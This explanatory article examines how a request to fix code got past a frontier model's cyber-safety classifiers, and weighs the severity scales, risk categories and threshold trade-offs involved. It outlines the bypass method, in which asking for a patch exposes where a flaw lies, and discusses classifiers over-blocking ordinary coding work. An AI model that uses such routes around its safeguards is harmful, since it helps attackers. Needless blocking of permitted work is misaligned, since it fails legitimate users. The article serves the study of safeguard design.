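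Anthropic regards the incident as minor. It says the Amazon method only got through requests in the classifiers' safety margin, which are probably harmless but blocked as a precaution. Its main evidence is that three weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. On this view, Fable 5 gave an attacker nothing that was not already available elsewhere.

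That evidence shows that these answers added little danger, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion. It doesn't show how the method would have worked on code with flaws that only the strongest models can find. If asking for a fix had got past the classifiers there too, the same wording would have unlocked much more dangerous abilities. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but testing weaker models on the flaws in the report can't rule out that it could.

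Arguably, nobody bypassed anything. The request contained no cipher, invented character or false credentials. Programmers routinely ask for help fixing code, and a model has to find the faults to fix them well. On this view, the mistake was to assume that a safeguard could separate finding flaws from fixing them, allowing one and forbidding the other.

### When the text doesn't show the purpose

A model must locate a security flaw to repair it, and the user can then see where the flaw was by comparing the code before and after. Defenders need the patch to prevent the flaw from being exploited, but Anthropic acknowledges that attackers can sometimes use a patch to work out how to exploit the flaw it fixes.

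Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups, and the Amazon case shows how hard it can be to keep them apart:

| Group | Example | Intended treatment by Fable 5's classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Developing exploits, or finding flaws that other available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
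| Benign | Debugging, or fixing simple or already known flaws | Allow |

A request to fix a file could belong to any of the last three groups, depending on how obscure the flaw is, and neither the user nor the classifier may know that until the model has found it. It also matters who is asking. Anthropic says legitimate high-risk work differs from an attack in who is doing it and with what authorization, but the owner of a program and a criminal who has copied its public code can send the same words.

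None of the three explanations of jailbreaks fits this situation well. The criminal's request contains no sign of a crime, so a model that helps hasn't misread it. Helping doesn't show that the model cares too little about harm either, since most people who send those words deserve help. Its habit of refusing hasn't failed, because the model recognised no danger that should have triggered a refusal. In the toy formula, the perceived harm (s) is low, as it should be for the average user.

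A more capable model can use subtler clues, such as a company's name in the code or a suspicious earlier message, and reasoning for longer might help it notice them. But if two users send identical conversations, a model that sees only the text has no basis for treating them differently.

FAR.AI deliberately avoided this problem in its audit. Half of the requests came from a set designed so that the harm lay in the information itself, not in the user's stated purpose. Timm and colleagues give the example of someone who asks how to get a gun to shoot a crowd. Without the stated purpose, this is just a question about getting a gun, so a request like it didn't qualify. Even then, their experts sometimes disagreed about whether chemistry and explosives requests had legitimate uses. Excluding ambiguous requests makes the audit a fairer test of safeguards, but it also means that a good score is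 little evidence of how a system would handle cases like Amazon's.

The severity of a jailbreak is also hard to judge. Anthropic and several partners are drafting a scale from 0 to 4 based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily they can find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to what existing tools provide scores 0 regardless of the other factors. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw in December 2021 would have been rated severe, but one that does so now scores 0 because every scanner can detect it.

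That is a reasonable measure of added danger, but it makes the rating of one company's safeguards depend on everyone else's. Once a poorly defended rival can do the same task, a jailbreak of the better-defended model is rated less severe, even though the jailbreak itself hasn't changed. FAR.AI describes the same dependence from the side of attackers, who can try another system when one refuses them.

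### The price of a wider safety margin

A developer who can't separate harmful requests from harmless ones can still choose which kind of mistake to make more often. A classifier typically scores how suspicious each request looks and blocks those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless requests.

Suppose a system receives 100,000 harmless requests and 100 harmful ones. Its classifier gives the harmless requests an average suspicion score of 0 and the harmful ones an average of 2. Scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. These numbers are invented. The last two rows change how well the classifier can tell the requests apart.

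| Situation | Threshold | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin | 2 | 2,300 | 50 |
| Wider margin | 1 | 15,900 | 16 |
| Very wide margin | 0 | 50,000 | 2 |
| Better classifier (harmful average of 3) | 1 | 15,900 | 2 |
| Purpose invisible (harmful average of 0) | 1 | 15,900 | 84 |

Each widening of the margin stops fewer additional attacks and blocks more additional harmless requests. Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 stops 34 more attacks but blocks 13,600 more harmless requests. Lowering it from 1 to 0 stops another 14 attacks and blocks another 34,100 harmless requests. A better classifier helps much more, catching as many attacks as the widest margin while blocking fewer than a third as many harmless requests. In the last row, where the text gives no evidence of purpose, the classifier blocks 16% of attacks and 16% of harmless requests,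 and moving the threshold changes both rates equally.

Anthropic faced this choice after the Amazon report. Its new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The company had already made Fable 5's margin much wider than any earlier model's. It accepted the resulting frustration so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

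Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but paddo notes that Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points lower on Terminal-Bench because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, Fable 5.1 lets users look for flaws in source code, which its predecessor often blocked, but keeps a wide safety margin elsewhere. The card reports no critical jailbreak.

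Developers can also reduce unsafe responses and needless refusals at the same time, as the better classifier does in the example. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra handled unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. The gains extended to serious cases where the danger came from the wider context rather than an explicit request. This suggests that the model became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more cautious, at least where the context contains a clue.

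When a conversation doesn't reveal the user's purpose, the system needs information from outside it. Anthropic intends to keep blocking high-risk security work on Fable 5 until it can limit access to people it knows are legitimate, as it already does with Mythos 5. OpenAI is more cautious with accounts it considers higher-risk. With these measures, a classifier doesn't have to guess a stranger's purpose from a request to fix some code, but the company needs reliable information about its users, which it doesn't always have. In June, Anthropic shut off two models for everyone because it couldn't check users' nationality.
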